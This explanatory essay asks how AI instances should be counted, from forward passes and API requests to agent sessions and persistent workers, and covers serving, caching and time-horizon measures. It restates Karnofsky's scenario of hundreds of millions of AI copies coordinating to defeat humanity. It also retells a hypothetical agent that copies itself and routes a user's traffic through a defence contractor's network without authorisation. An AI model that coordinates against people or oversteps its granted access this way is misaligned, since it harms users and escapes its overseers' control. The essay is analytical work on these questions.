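# What counts as one AI instance: API calls, agent sessions and persistent workers

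## Why a count of AIs needs a unit

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough hardware to run many copies at once. Writers on advanced AI often use this fact to estimate how many AIs there could be. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI, running for about a year each. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of "millions of instances" and asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

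Karnofsky's argument depends on the number of AIs, because he assumes that each can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. The number would hardly matter under the more familiar worry about superintelligence, a system so far ahead of people that it could invent new weapons or break into computers all over the world. Karnofsky supposes that the AIs he describes coordinate against humanity and argues that they could still win, because several hundred million of them would equal something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. He gives a similar reply to the objection that rival companies and governments would each have their own AIs and so keep a balance: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

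That comparison works only if one copy is the counterpart of one person. If a "copy" is a single answer finished in four seconds, a large chatbot service runs several hundred million copies a day, but these are not equivalent to several hundred million people. If a copy works around the clock for a year at ten times human speed, the headcount greatly understates how much work the copies do. In *Counting (on) large language models*, the philosophers Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) complain that much of the academic literature presupposes some answer to what a single AI is, yet lacks a framework for counting them.

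### What happens when a model runs

Training produces a model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Copying a model means copying the file that stores its weights. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the input through the model is called a forward pass, and in ordinary generation it produces probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 400-token answer takes about 400 passes.

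Even this smallest unit, one pass through the network, can be counted in two ways. In *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which part of a language model might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count one pass for every token, including those the user typed, so an 11-token prompt takes 11 passes. The engineers who run these systems count differently, because a prompt already exists in full when it arrives and the hardware can process a long stretch of it together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, gives blocks of up to 8,192 tokens. An 11-token prompt takes one pass if we count runs of the machine.

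A pass takes account only of the text fed into it, up to a limit in tokens called the model's context window. Conversations don't ordinarily change the model's weights, so the model can use the user's first message when answering the tenth only if the first is fed in again. The software around the model therefore keeps a transcript of what the user wrote, what the model produced and, if the model has tools, the commands it issued and their results. The software feeds this transcript back in with each new message.

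Without the KV cache, a model would have to reprocess the whole transcript for every new token, which would waste a lot of computation. For each token, each attention layer (the part of the network that lets one position in a text draw on earlier positions) computes pairs of vectors, each made up of a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. For a later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the serving software stores them in the cache instead of computing them again.

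The store grows with every token. Llama 3 70B, an older and fairly small model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values in each, so it stores 640 key-value pairs per token. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that the model can draw on 64,000 pairs by the 101st token. Each key and each value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes, so the store needs about a third of a megabyte per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a transcript of 100,000 tokens.

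Engineers therefore care a good deal about where a cache sits, and they handle it in different ways. The routing software in the *Beam Model Technical Report* keeps a task on the same part of the hardware between tool calls, so that the cache is still there when the task resumes. Llumnix, another serving system, moves a half-finished request and its cache to other hardware. *ModelLess* (2026), a system for sharing graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the computing) among jobs of different priority, takes the chips away from a job when a more urgent one arrives and later rebuilds the cache from the text. The user sees one continuous conversation with each method, which makes it hard to count AIs by looking at the hardware.

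### From a forward pass to a team

For example, a developer might ask an AI to fix an online shop that prints yesterday's date on invoices for customers in Auckland. An API is the channel through which one program calls another. The harness is the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and keeps the transcript.

| Unit | What it is | In the invoice bug |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | One run of the input through the network, which yields the next token | The word "return" in a line of code |
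| Stream | One sequence of text that the model is generating at a given moment | The line of code as it grows, while the same chips generate text for strangers |
| Request | One API call: text goes in, an answer comes out, the exchange ends | The transcript so far goes in, and an instruction to open the invoice file comes out |
| Session | A chain of requests that share one transcript and aim at a task | Forty requests: find the file, write a test that fails, change the code, run the test again |
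| Persistent worker | A role with its own memory, permissions and tasks that outlasts any one session | The shop's maintenance agent, with access to the code and notes on last month's bugs |
| Team | Several sessions that divide one task or exchange messages | One session writes the fix, another hunts for the same mistake elsewhere, another checks the result |

Coding agents work roughly like this. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), describes an agent that plans, gathers information, tries things in a loop and readjusts when it hits an obstacle. It may also hand parts of the job to subagents with planning loops of their own. If the invoice bug took three sessions of forty requests each, and each answer ran to 300 tokens, then possible answers to "how many AIs fixed it?" include one, three, 120 and 36,000, all for the same afternoon's work.

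The levels don't nest perfectly. A single request for several alternative answers opens several streams. A persistent worker can have two sessions going at once, or none. A session often has no stream because the harness is running the shop's tests and the model is idle until the results come back.

The ladder also doesn't settle which rung should be called "an AI". Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story set in 2030, in which a man's AI agent offers to speed up his home internet and creates seventeen copies of itself to do so. The copies call in several AI systems from other companies. Three months later FBI agents are at his door, because something in this group routed his traffic through a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask, "How many AI actors are there in this story?" Counting only the original agent and its copies, the answer could be one, since they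 started out identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The story gives the number of copies, so missing facts alone can't explain why the question stays open.

### What people mean by "instance"

"Instance" looks like the obvious word for the thing to count. Unfortunately several trades use it, and they use it for different things.

Engineers who serve models to customers usually use "instance" to mean a replica, which is one set of the weights loaded on a group of chips and ready for traffic. *WarmServe* (2025), a system for running several models on a shared pool of GPUs, gives each instance its own chips and adds instances of a model when demand for it rises. Each instance handles many requests in a batch, so many conversations can pass through it. *Simple is Better* (2026), a paper on request scheduling, also uses the word for a piece of infrastructure in the sentence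 "Our instance runs vLLM-v1", where vLLM is a serving program.

Amodei's instances can each pursue an unrelated task or work together as human colleagues would, and within a few lines he calls them "copies". These are closer to sessions or persistent workers than to replicas, since a replica has no task of its own and processes fragments of other people's tasks. The essay doesn't specify whether he means sessions or persistent workers, and the difference matters only when someone tries to check the number.

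The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin distinguish two meanings of "instance". A physical instance is hardware that is running the model, and a virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The two counts can differ because one conversation can move between data centres from message to message, and one GPU can process many conversations in parallel. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a hardware instance.

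The engineers' instance and the philosophers' virtual instance also persist under different conditions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training in which a serving instance regularly pauses, loads a new version of the weights, checks it and resumes. The engineers count this as the same instance throughout. A virtual instance, however, is tied to a particular model, so if new weights make a new model, a conversation that continues across the update involves two virtual instances.

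The choice of unit also makes a large numerical difference. Suppose a replica occupies eight GPUs and generates 100 streams at once. A million "instances" then need eight million GPUs if the word means replicas, and 80,000 if it means conversations in which the model is generating text at that moment.

### Existing, running and working

Once the unit is fixed, there is still a choice of what to count: how many units exist, how many are running at a given moment, or how much work they do over a period. People seldom specify which they mean for human employees, because the three figures are closely related. An employee on the payroll works something like forty hours a week, so the size of the payroll gives a fair idea of the other two. The three figures have no such fixed relationship for AI systems.

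Say a software company keeps one maintenance agent, with its own notes, permissions and queue, for each of its 600 code repositories. Each agent gets four bug reports a day, spread evenly around the clock, and opens a session for each report. A session stays open for 30 minutes. The model generates text for 10 of those minutes and waits for tests to finish for the other 20.

The company has 600 persistent workers. Together they run 2,400 half-hour sessions a day, or 1,200 session-hours, so 50 sessions are open at a typical moment. The model is generating tokens for 400 of those hours, which means it is generating in only about 17 sessions at a typical moment. At 50 tokens a second, it produces 72 million tokens a day. The company could say in a press release that it runs 600 AIs, or 50, or 17, or that 2,400 AI agents fix its bugs every day, and all of these figures would describe the same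 system.

The figures can also change independently. If the first report of the day reached all 600 agents at nine in the morning, there would be 600 open sessions and about 200 active streams for half an hour, but the day's total work would be the same. If the company set up another 6,000 agents for repositories that nobody touches, the number of agents would rise elevenfold, but they would only take up some disk space and would add no computation.

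In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller (2026) faces this choice when he forecasts how many AI systems with goals, personalities and the like there will be by 2050. He notes that adding up computation would avoid the question of where one individual ends and the next begins, but the total would then need interpreting, and the result would depend heavily on how much of the time the systems are in use. He mostly counts individuals by the roles they fill. For example, if one model on one cluster of GPUs holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, he wants to count a hundred individuals.

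That seems a sensible choice for a forecast about companionship and moral status. It would be a poor one for Karnofsky's question, because an idle agent stored as a file of notes threatens nobody until a chip is free to run it. For that question, the number of agents that could run at once matters more, together with how much each gets done. If the company in the example bought chips that generate text twice as fast, its agents would fix the same bugs with about 8 active streams instead of 17. Anyone who counted only active streams would report that the company's AI workforce had halved, even though it was doing the same amount of work.

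## Forward passes, parallel streams and API calls

Suppose fixing the invoice bug takes one session of forty requests, and the eleventh carries a transcript of 20,000 tokens. The model responds with a 300-token instruction to open the file that prints the date. The developer sees one exchange with one AI, but the eight chips in the data centre that produce this answer are also producing text for about a hundred other users, and the twelfth request may go to different chips.

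### One request from arrival to answer

The request first reaches a scheduler, a program that distributes traffic among the replicas. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a scheduling paper mostly from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes two phases after that, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the replica processes the prompt's 20,000 tokens together in large blocks, stores their keys and values in the cache, and computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. During decoding, it generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. At 50 tokens a second, 300 tokens take six seconds.

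A stream ends when the model produces a marker that ends the answer, or when the answer reaches a limit set by the client. Another user's request then takes its place. The server can free the memory that held the cache, or keep the cache for a while, often in cheaper memory outside the GPU, in case a later request continues the same transcript.

Some operators run prefill and decoding on different machines because the two phases interfere with each other on shared chips. Prefill requires heavy computation, while decoding has to deliver each token quickly. One group of chips reads the prompt and sends the finished cache over a fast network to a second group, which writes the answer. Each group holds its own full set of weights, so two replicas work on a single request.

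### Why one replica serves many streams

During those six seconds the replica is also serving other users. To produce one token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic that follows (*Queue management for slo-oriented large language model serving*, 2024). Once the weights have reached the processor, applying them to another hundred streams takes very little extra time, so the replica processes many streams together, which engineers call batching.

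A rough calculation for Llama 3 70B shows how much sharing a replica matters. The model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. Suppose a replica runs on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. If a single stream with a 10,000-token transcript has the replica to itself, each pass reads the weights and a 3.3-gigabyte cache. That takes a little over five milliseconds, so the stream gets about 190 tokens a second. With 120 such streams, each pass reads the weights once and all 120 caches. The weights and caches total 533 gigabytes, and reading them takes 20 milliseconds. Each stream slows to 50 tokens a second, but the replica produces about 6,000 in total. A real system would fall short of these figures because they count only the time spent reading memory. Still, a gain of about thirty times explains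 why operators don't like to leave a replica to one user.

Memory limits how many streams can run at once. The weights take up a fixed amount. In an example from *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model fill about 65% of a single GPU's memory, and most of the rest is available for caches. In the Llama example, 500 gigabytes remain after the weights, enough for about 150 transcripts of 10,000 tokens or 15 transcripts of 100,000. An estimate of how many streams a company can run is therefore of little use without a transcript length, since the number could fall tenfold on the same hardware if customers started pasting in whole books.

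The streams in a batch don't have to start and finish together. Early servers waited for a whole batch to finish before they admitted new requests, so a ten-word answer could wait for a ten-page one. *LLMRunner* (2026) credits the change to Orca, a serving system whose scheduler can admit new requests between passes. The shop's stream can join a running batch and leave it 300 passes later, while other streams join and leave around it.

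One stream also uses many chips. The 140 gigabytes of weights don't fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100, so the operator splits them across eight. In a common arrangement, each chip computes part of every layer and exchanges results with the others. All eight chips then work on every token of the shop's answer, and on the other 119 streams as well.

### Why a conversation moves between machines

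When the file is open, the harness sends the twelfth request, which contains the eleventh request, its answer and the contents of the file. In the traffic Zou and colleagues analysed, the median gap between two requests in one session was 20.8 seconds, and 90% of the gaps were under about two minutes. Because so little time passes and so little of the text is new, 80.6% of requests could reuse stored work for at least 90% of the prompt, which is a good reason to send the twelfth request to the replica that served the eleventh.

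The queue at that replica may be a reason to send the request elsewhere. Zou and colleagues replayed an hour of traffic, 4,036 requests, on four replicas for prefill and four for decoding. When they tied each session to the replica that had served its first request, users waited an average of 5.5 seconds for the first token, and half of that time was spent in the queue. A scheduler that moved sessions away from overloaded replicas cut the wait to 3.3 seconds. The model had only seven billion parameters, so these times won't carry over to a large commercial service.

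The conflict probably carries over, because it follows from how queues behave. In the standard model of a single queue, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the server is busy. This ratio is 1 when the server is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. It is therefore better to send a request to an idle replica than to one that is nearly full.

Vesta, the scheduler that Zou and colleagues propose, separates the two considerations. It gives each session a fixed "holder", which keeps the cache, and chooses an "executor" for each request. If the executor is a different replica, it fetches the cache from the holder, generates the answer and sends the new keys and values back. In tests with 32 replicas, the average wait for the first token was 57.8% shorter than with the best earlier scheduler. A session of forty requests could run on ten replicas, and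 the developer would notice only that the answers came sooner.

### The forward pass as a unit

A forward pass is easy to define but a poor candidate for "an AI", partly because it does a nearly fixed amount of computation whatever the question. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so Llama 3 70B needs about 140 billion operations to produce a token, whether that token is a comma or the answer to a hard problem. Attending to the earlier text adds about 2% to this over 1,000 tokens, and over 100,000 tokens it takes nearly twice as much computation as the weights do. This addition depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the problem. A model can do more computation on a harder problem only by writing more tokens.

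A single pass also can't do much. The instruction to open the invoice file is 300 tokens long, so no single pass can produce it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, has an example that is about as close as possible to a worker that lasts for one pass. The developer asks which of three Latin names means "ant", writes the start of the answer up to an opening bracket, and limits the model to one token. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly adds the letter C. One generated token completes the job because the developer has reduced the job to supplying one letter.

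Newer Claude models don't let the developer begin the answer this way. In the guide's version for Claude Opus 5.5, the model reasons before it answers and uses 32 tokens to arrive at the same letter. Counting forward passes would show that the newer model did about 32 times as much computation, but the result is the same.

The two ways of counting passes give very different totals when streams share a replica. If 120 streams each produce 50 tokens a second, the replica runs 50 times a second, but counting one pass per token gives 6,000 passes a second. Some operators also use a small model to draft several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass, so the large model makes fewer passes than there are tokens. Pass counts measure how busy the machines are, which helps in estimating electricity, cost and hardware needs, but they don't determine the number of workers.

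### What remains between calls

A request looks more like a unit of work, since something goes in and an answer comes out. But once the eleventh answer has gone out, the model has no record that the shop exists. OpenAI's documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic describes its Messages API as stateless by default. That is why the harness resends the transcript each time, by a rule that Zou and colleagues write as

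ctx(rᵢ₊₁) = ctx(rᵢ) ⊕ yᵢ ⊕ oᵢ ⊕ uᵢ

where ctx(rᵢ) is the text that goes in with request i, yᵢ is the model's answer, oᵢ is the output of any tools, uᵢ is anything the user has added, and ⊕ means putting one text after another.

The client supplies the transcript and can therefore invent parts of it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier answers in a transcript don't have to come from Claude and that developers can write their own. A transcript with twenty answers from "the assistant" may therefore have involved only one request. A developer can also send the same transcript twice with different last messages, which creates two conversations with a shared past without requiring any change inside the model.

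Providers offer ways to avoid resending the whole conversation. With OpenAI, developers can store a conversation under an identifier or link a request to the earlier response it follows. Anthropic has a trial feature called message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. In each case, the client sends only the new message and the provider supplies the rest. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input because the transcript still goes into the model. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default and stored conversations for longer, so a conversation can be stored for months without using any computation.

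Prompt caching saves money in a different way: the provider keeps the keys and values from one request so that the next doesn't have to recompute them. In the forty-request session, let the transcript start at 10,000 tokens and grow by 1,000 with each request. The harness sends 1.18 million tokens over the whole session, of which only 49,000 are new. At the prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, which comes to $4.96 without a cache. With a cache, new text costs $5 per million and text already in the cache costs $0.20 per million. The same session then costs about $0.71, provided that each request starts within five minutes of the one before. (Anthropic also sells a cache that lasts an hour.)

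A system can keep a cache between requests and still be stateless, because a server that loses the cache can rebuild it from the transcript. Such caches have become common since 2023, when *Stateful Large Language Model Serving with Pensieve* described existing serving systems as stateless across requests. Anthropic states that caching has no effect on the output, and that a cache works only if the stored part of the prompt matches exactly. A developer who returns after the cache has expired will pay more for the next request, but the model will have the same information as before.

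Where a conversation is stored can matter if the client keeps a faulty transcript. OpenAI's reasoning models return their reasoning in encrypted form, and the client has to send it back with the next request. A poorly written harness might drop it because it is unreadable, leaving the model without its earlier reasoning. Storing the conversation with OpenAI avoids this mistake. The benefit comes from the text the model receives, regardless of where that text was stored.

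### The same prompt a thousand times

If the developer sends one question about time zones to the same model a thousand times, there is one model, a thousand requests and up to a thousand streams. At 120 streams per replica, nine replicas could handle all the requests at once, or one replica could handle them in nine rounds.

The server may not store a thousand separate copies of the prompt. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how servers manage their caches, explains that requests that begin with the same text can share blocks of memory up to the point where their texts diverge. On Anthropic's service, a cache entry becomes available only when the first response begins, so a thousand requests sent at the same instant would get little benefit from it. A developer who waited for the first response to begin before sending the other 999 requests would pay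 far less for them.

How much useful work the thousand answers represent depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, the answers will be the same or nearly the same, and 999 of them are redundant. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the answers will differ, and the developer can take a vote among them. That can be useful, but it isn't much like asking a thousand programmers with different training and experience, because all the answers come from the same weights and the same prompt. If the model has learned a wrong rule about daylight saving time in Auckland, most of the answers will probably contain it.

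### Retries and requests that produce nothing

Harnesses often resend a request when something goes wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries up to twice when it can't parse the model's instruction to use a tool. One step of the invoice job can therefore take three requests, two of which produce nothing usable.

Failed requests differ in how much computation they use. A provider uses almost none when it rejects a request because the customer has exceeded a limit. A malformed instruction takes as much computation to generate as a good one. If the connection breaks just before the answer arrives, the replica has already generated the whole answer, and the harness will request it again. In each of these cases, a server log may show two requests although the developer got one answer.

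Some requests aren't meant to produce an answer. Anthropic lets developers set the output limit to zero, so that the model reads a long prompt, stores it in the cache and stops. A company might send such a request every few minutes overnight so that the first customer in the morning doesn't have to wait. This would add a hundred or more requests to the daily total without generating any text.

### Several attempts inside one request

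A user who asks one question and gets one reply may also not see all the work done in between. The Deep Think mode of Google's Gemini models uses what the company calls parallel thinking. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model can "generate many ideas at once", consider them together, and revise or combine them before it answers. Google first offered the mode to users in its app and later extended it to developers, according to *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

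Suppose such a mode runs eight attempts of 20,000 tokens each and then writes a final answer. The attempts run in parallel, so the user waits only a little longer than for one, but the computation is about eight times as large. A developer could build much the same thing by sending eight ordinary requests and then a ninth that contains the eight answers and asks for the best. The log would then show nine requests for work that the built-in mode does in one. The number of requests therefore depends on whether the provider or the developer coordinates the attempts.

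Someone comparing the system with human staff would do better to count the eight attempts as one worker than as eight, because they all work on the same question and produce at most one answer. Running all eight costs eight times as much as running one, but it makes the worker more reliable, since one approach may solve a hard problem when others fail.

### Several models in one conversation

One conversation can also involve several models, though users tend to assume it involves only one. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools needed and any preference the user stated, according to Knowt's *GPT-5 System Card Notes*, a set of study notes on OpenAI's document. A smaller version took over when a user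 reached the usage limit. Other services switch models when one fails. A developer can give OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* feature a list of models, possibly from different companies, and the service tries the next one if the first is down, is overloaded or refuses to reply.

Anthropic's API can switch models within a single call. Some of its models run with safety classifiers, programs that check requests and stop those that look dangerous. When the feature described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* is on, the API reruns a stopped request on another model. In the sample response, Claude Fable 5 declines a request that a classifier has flagged as a cybersecurity risk, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The developer gets one reply with a record of both attempts. The record lists 535 input tokens for the first model and 412 for the second, probably because the two models split the same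 text into tokens differently.

A classifier can also trigger a switch to a second model while the first is partway through its answer. If the developer has chosen to receive the text as the model writes it, the second model continues from where the first stopped, so the finished answer comes from both. If the developer has asked for the whole answer at the end, the API omits the unfinished part and the second model starts from the beginning, so the answer comes from the second model alone. Each switch brings in a new virtual instance in Beckmann and Butlin's sense, though whether that makes a new individual is a philosophical question.

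Very little passes from the first model to the second. A model can't use keys and values computed with another model's weights, so, as Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains, the conversation has to go into the new model's cache from scratch. If the switch comes mid-answer, the second model continues from the visible text the first had written, but receives none of the first model's reasoning.

After a switch, the API tries for about an hour to send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, because the first would probably decline again. In Anthropic's own apps, the second model stays selected until the user changes it back, and a label shows which model gave each answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A reader of the transcript could count the models involved from those labels, but not from the number of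 requests alone.

### What a count of requests measures

Requests are convenient to count because each one has a time, a length and a price. The total measures traffic, like the number of phone calls that pass through an exchange. It shows how often a person or program asked for a next piece of text.

By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one takes. Suppose a chatbot service answers 300 million requests a day and takes an average of four seconds to generate each answer. About 3,470 requests arrive every second, so about 13,900 streams are active on average. At 120 streams per replica, they would fit on 116 replicas, although the company would need many more for the busy hours. 13,900 is much closer than 300 million to what forecasts such as *AI 2027* mean by copies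 running in parallel.

The number of requests is a poor measure even of work done. One request may be for a single letter and another for a hundred pages. An agent that gives one command per request may need forty requests for a job that another agent finishes in eight by giving five commands at a time. When Claude Code's retry limit went from one to two, the number of requests could go up even if it fixed no more bugs.

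Counting each request as a separate worker is most misleading for agents, because an agent's requests come one after another. The log shows forty requests from the shop about the invoice bug, but only one ran at a time. The eleventh, for example, contained the answer to the tenth, so it could not have started until the tenth had finished. Someone who counted the requests in the log might wrongly conclude that forty AIs had worked on the bug.

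## Agent sessions: many calls joined by one task

The forty requests about the invoice bug belong together because one harness sent them in order, each with the record of the earlier ones. Providers can't always see this connection. When Anthropic studied how people use AI agents, it could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it owns that product. In traffic from other companies' software, it could see individual actions but not how they combined into longer pieces of work. A provider may therefore know exactly how many requests it answered last month but only roughly how many sessions they came from.

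### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a job. For the invoice bug, the steps would be:

1. The harness puts together the first prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of tools, notes on which folders the agent may change, and the developer's message about the wrong date.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model generates either a reply to the developer or a tool call, which is a piece of text that names a tool and says what to do with it, such as searching the code for "invoice date".
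3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the search. The model generates nothing during this step.
4. The harness adds the tool call and its result to the transcript.
5. The harness sends the longer transcript to the model, and the process repeats from step 2 until the model generates a reply without a tool call.

Bolin calls everything from the developer's message to the reply a turn. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and a session can include many turns, since the developer's next message goes at the end of the same transcript. A turn can end before the task is finished, because the reply may be a question, such as whether credit notes need the same fix. The main product is usually the changed code on the developer's machine, which the reply describes.

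Codex tries to add to the transcript rather than edit it, so that the provider's cache still matches. If the developer moves to another folder during the session, Codex adds a note about the move and leaves the original folder description in place. An early version of Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which made the provider process the text again.

### What a session consists of

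A session has four parts, and three of them are replaceable while it is in progress.

| Part | What it does | What happens if it changes mid-session |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates replies and tool calls | Another model can continue from the transcript, but needs a new cache |
| Harness | Calls the model, runs the tools, keeps the records | A new harness can read the records and continue |
| Transcript | Tells the model what has happened so far | The harness can shorten it, but without any record the session can't continue |
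| Working environment | Holds the files and programs that the tools act on | The harness can set up a new one, but unsaved changes may be gone |

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs agents for customers. In the first design, the harness, the records and the working environment shared one container, an isolated space for running software on a server. If the container failed, the whole session was lost, so Anthropic later separated the three parts.

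Anthropic then moved the harness and the records out of the container. The harness now uses the container like any other tool. If the container dies, the harness passes an error message to Claude, and Claude can try again with a new container. If the harness crashes, another one starts, reads the log of events and continues from the last one. The median time to the first token also fell by roughly 60%, because a session no longer waits for a container that it may never use.

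The first design also ran code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials for other services. An attacker who got hold of them could have started new sessions without the original restrictions, so Anthropic now keeps the credentials where code in the container can't reach them.

Anthropic uses the word "session" for the log, which makes some sense because the log is the part that has to persist. The log can differ from the transcript, since the log contains everything that happened, while the harness may send the model only a selection.

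Replacing a part can still cause trouble. If Claude had changed the invoice file only in the old container, the log would record an edit that no longer existed. A harness can also crash after a tool runs but before recording the result. If the tool had just sent a customer a refund, the next harness might send a second one.

### Why open sessions outnumber active streams

As with the 600 maintenance agents, a session has no active stream while it waits for tests. The duty cycle is the share of a session's open time in which the model is generating. If each session has at most one stream at a time, then across many sessions

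active streams = open sessions × average duty cycle

Companies seldom publish duty cycles, but the invoice session allows a rough estimate. Its forty answers take six seconds each to generate, or four minutes in total. Suppose 20 seconds pass between each answer and the next request, which is close to the median gap that Zou and colleagues found in real traffic. The 39 waits then add up to 13 minutes, so the session is open for 17 minutes and has a duty cycle of about 24%. The figure could be higher if the model reasons at length before each answer, or lower if the session waits for slow tests.

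A session can wait much longer for a person than for a tool. Codex can ask for permission before it runs a command, and if the developer is at lunch, the session may do nothing for an hour. Developers can use this time by running several sessions side by side, though jellyfishresearch's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that Claude Code users mostly run only one or two agents at once. If a thousand developers each had two sessions open at a duty cycle of 24%, the 2,000 open sessions would produce only about 480 active streams, which four replicas could handle at 120 streams each.

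The duty cycle also limits how much a faster model helps. If the model generated text twice as fast, generation would take two minutes instead of four, but the waiting would still take 13. The session would take 15 minutes instead of 17, and its duty cycle would fall to 13%. Even if the model answered instantly, the session would take 13 minutes. Anyone estimating that AIs work at ten times human speed therefore has to assume that their tools also get faster or that their tasks involve little waiting.

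### When a session is paused, summarised, copied or moved to a new model

Suppose the developer closes the laptop after the twentieth request and comes back a week later. The harness still has the transcript, so the model can continue from the failed test. Its input contains no sign of the gap unless the harness adds the date. This is still one session because the record and the task are the same. But if a colleague has rewritten the invoice file in the meantime, the transcript describes code that no longer exists.

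The pause greatly affects a count of running AIs. Including the week-long pause lowers the session's duty cycle from 24% to 0.04%. A company that never closed old sessions could report millions of open ones while its chips were idle. A useful count of open sessions needs a cut-off, such as a request within the last ten minutes, and the result depends on which cut-off the company chooses.

In a long session, the transcript can outgrow the context window. If it starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each request, it reaches 200,000 after 190 requests. The harness has to shorten the transcript before it exceeds the limit, which engineers call compaction. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier conversation. Codex now compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length. According to Bolin, the shortened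 version includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the original.

It makes sense to treat the session as the same one before and after compaction, because the task continues and the new transcript comes from the old one. But the model may have less information afterward. If the summary omits the developer's initial instruction not to touch the tax code, the model might change that code. It is hard to predict which details later steps will need, so Anthropic's service keeps the full log and lets the agent look up earlier events.

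Another option is to count a new AI whenever the model starts with a fresh context, but then the count depends on how engineers designed the harness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so it added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this and didn't need the resets. Under this rule, a long job might involve five AIs with Sonnet 4.5 and one with Opus 4.5, even if the result was the same.

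The developer might also copy the session after the twentieth request to compare two repairs, one in the database and one in the invoice template. Each session then makes twenty more requests, so each transcript contains forty. Adding the two transcripts together gives eighty requests, but the model answered only sixty, because the first twenty appear in both.

Once they separate, they are two sessions, because each receives results that the other doesn't. By this rule, the agent and its seventeen copies in Arbel and colleagues' story would be at least eighteen sessions, whether or not they are eighteen agents. The two invoice sessions are less independent than two that started from scratch, since any mistake in the first twenty requests affects both. They also need separate copies of the files, because if both edit the same folder, each will find changes that aren't in its own transcript.

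A session can also continue after a change of model. If the developer switches to a newer model, Codex replaces some of its instructions with ones for the new model, which then continues from tool calls that the old model made. There is still one transcript and one task, so this is one session with two virtual instances. Chalmers calls such a series of virtual instances in one conversation a thread.

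The definition is least clear when the transcript continues but the task changes. After the invoice fix, the developer might ask for a new discount page in the same window. In its research on what people do with Claude Code, Anthropic assigns each session to whichever of nine kinds of activity describes it best. This is sensible for statistics, but a session that covered two separate jobs would count only once.

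### How long a task a session can complete

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR hired programmers and timed how long they took to do the tasks. One task, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took them about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

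METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and one way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 33% on a 24-hour task. The harness affects the result too, so the horizon describes a model together with the software around it.

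In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a new set of tasks, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit.

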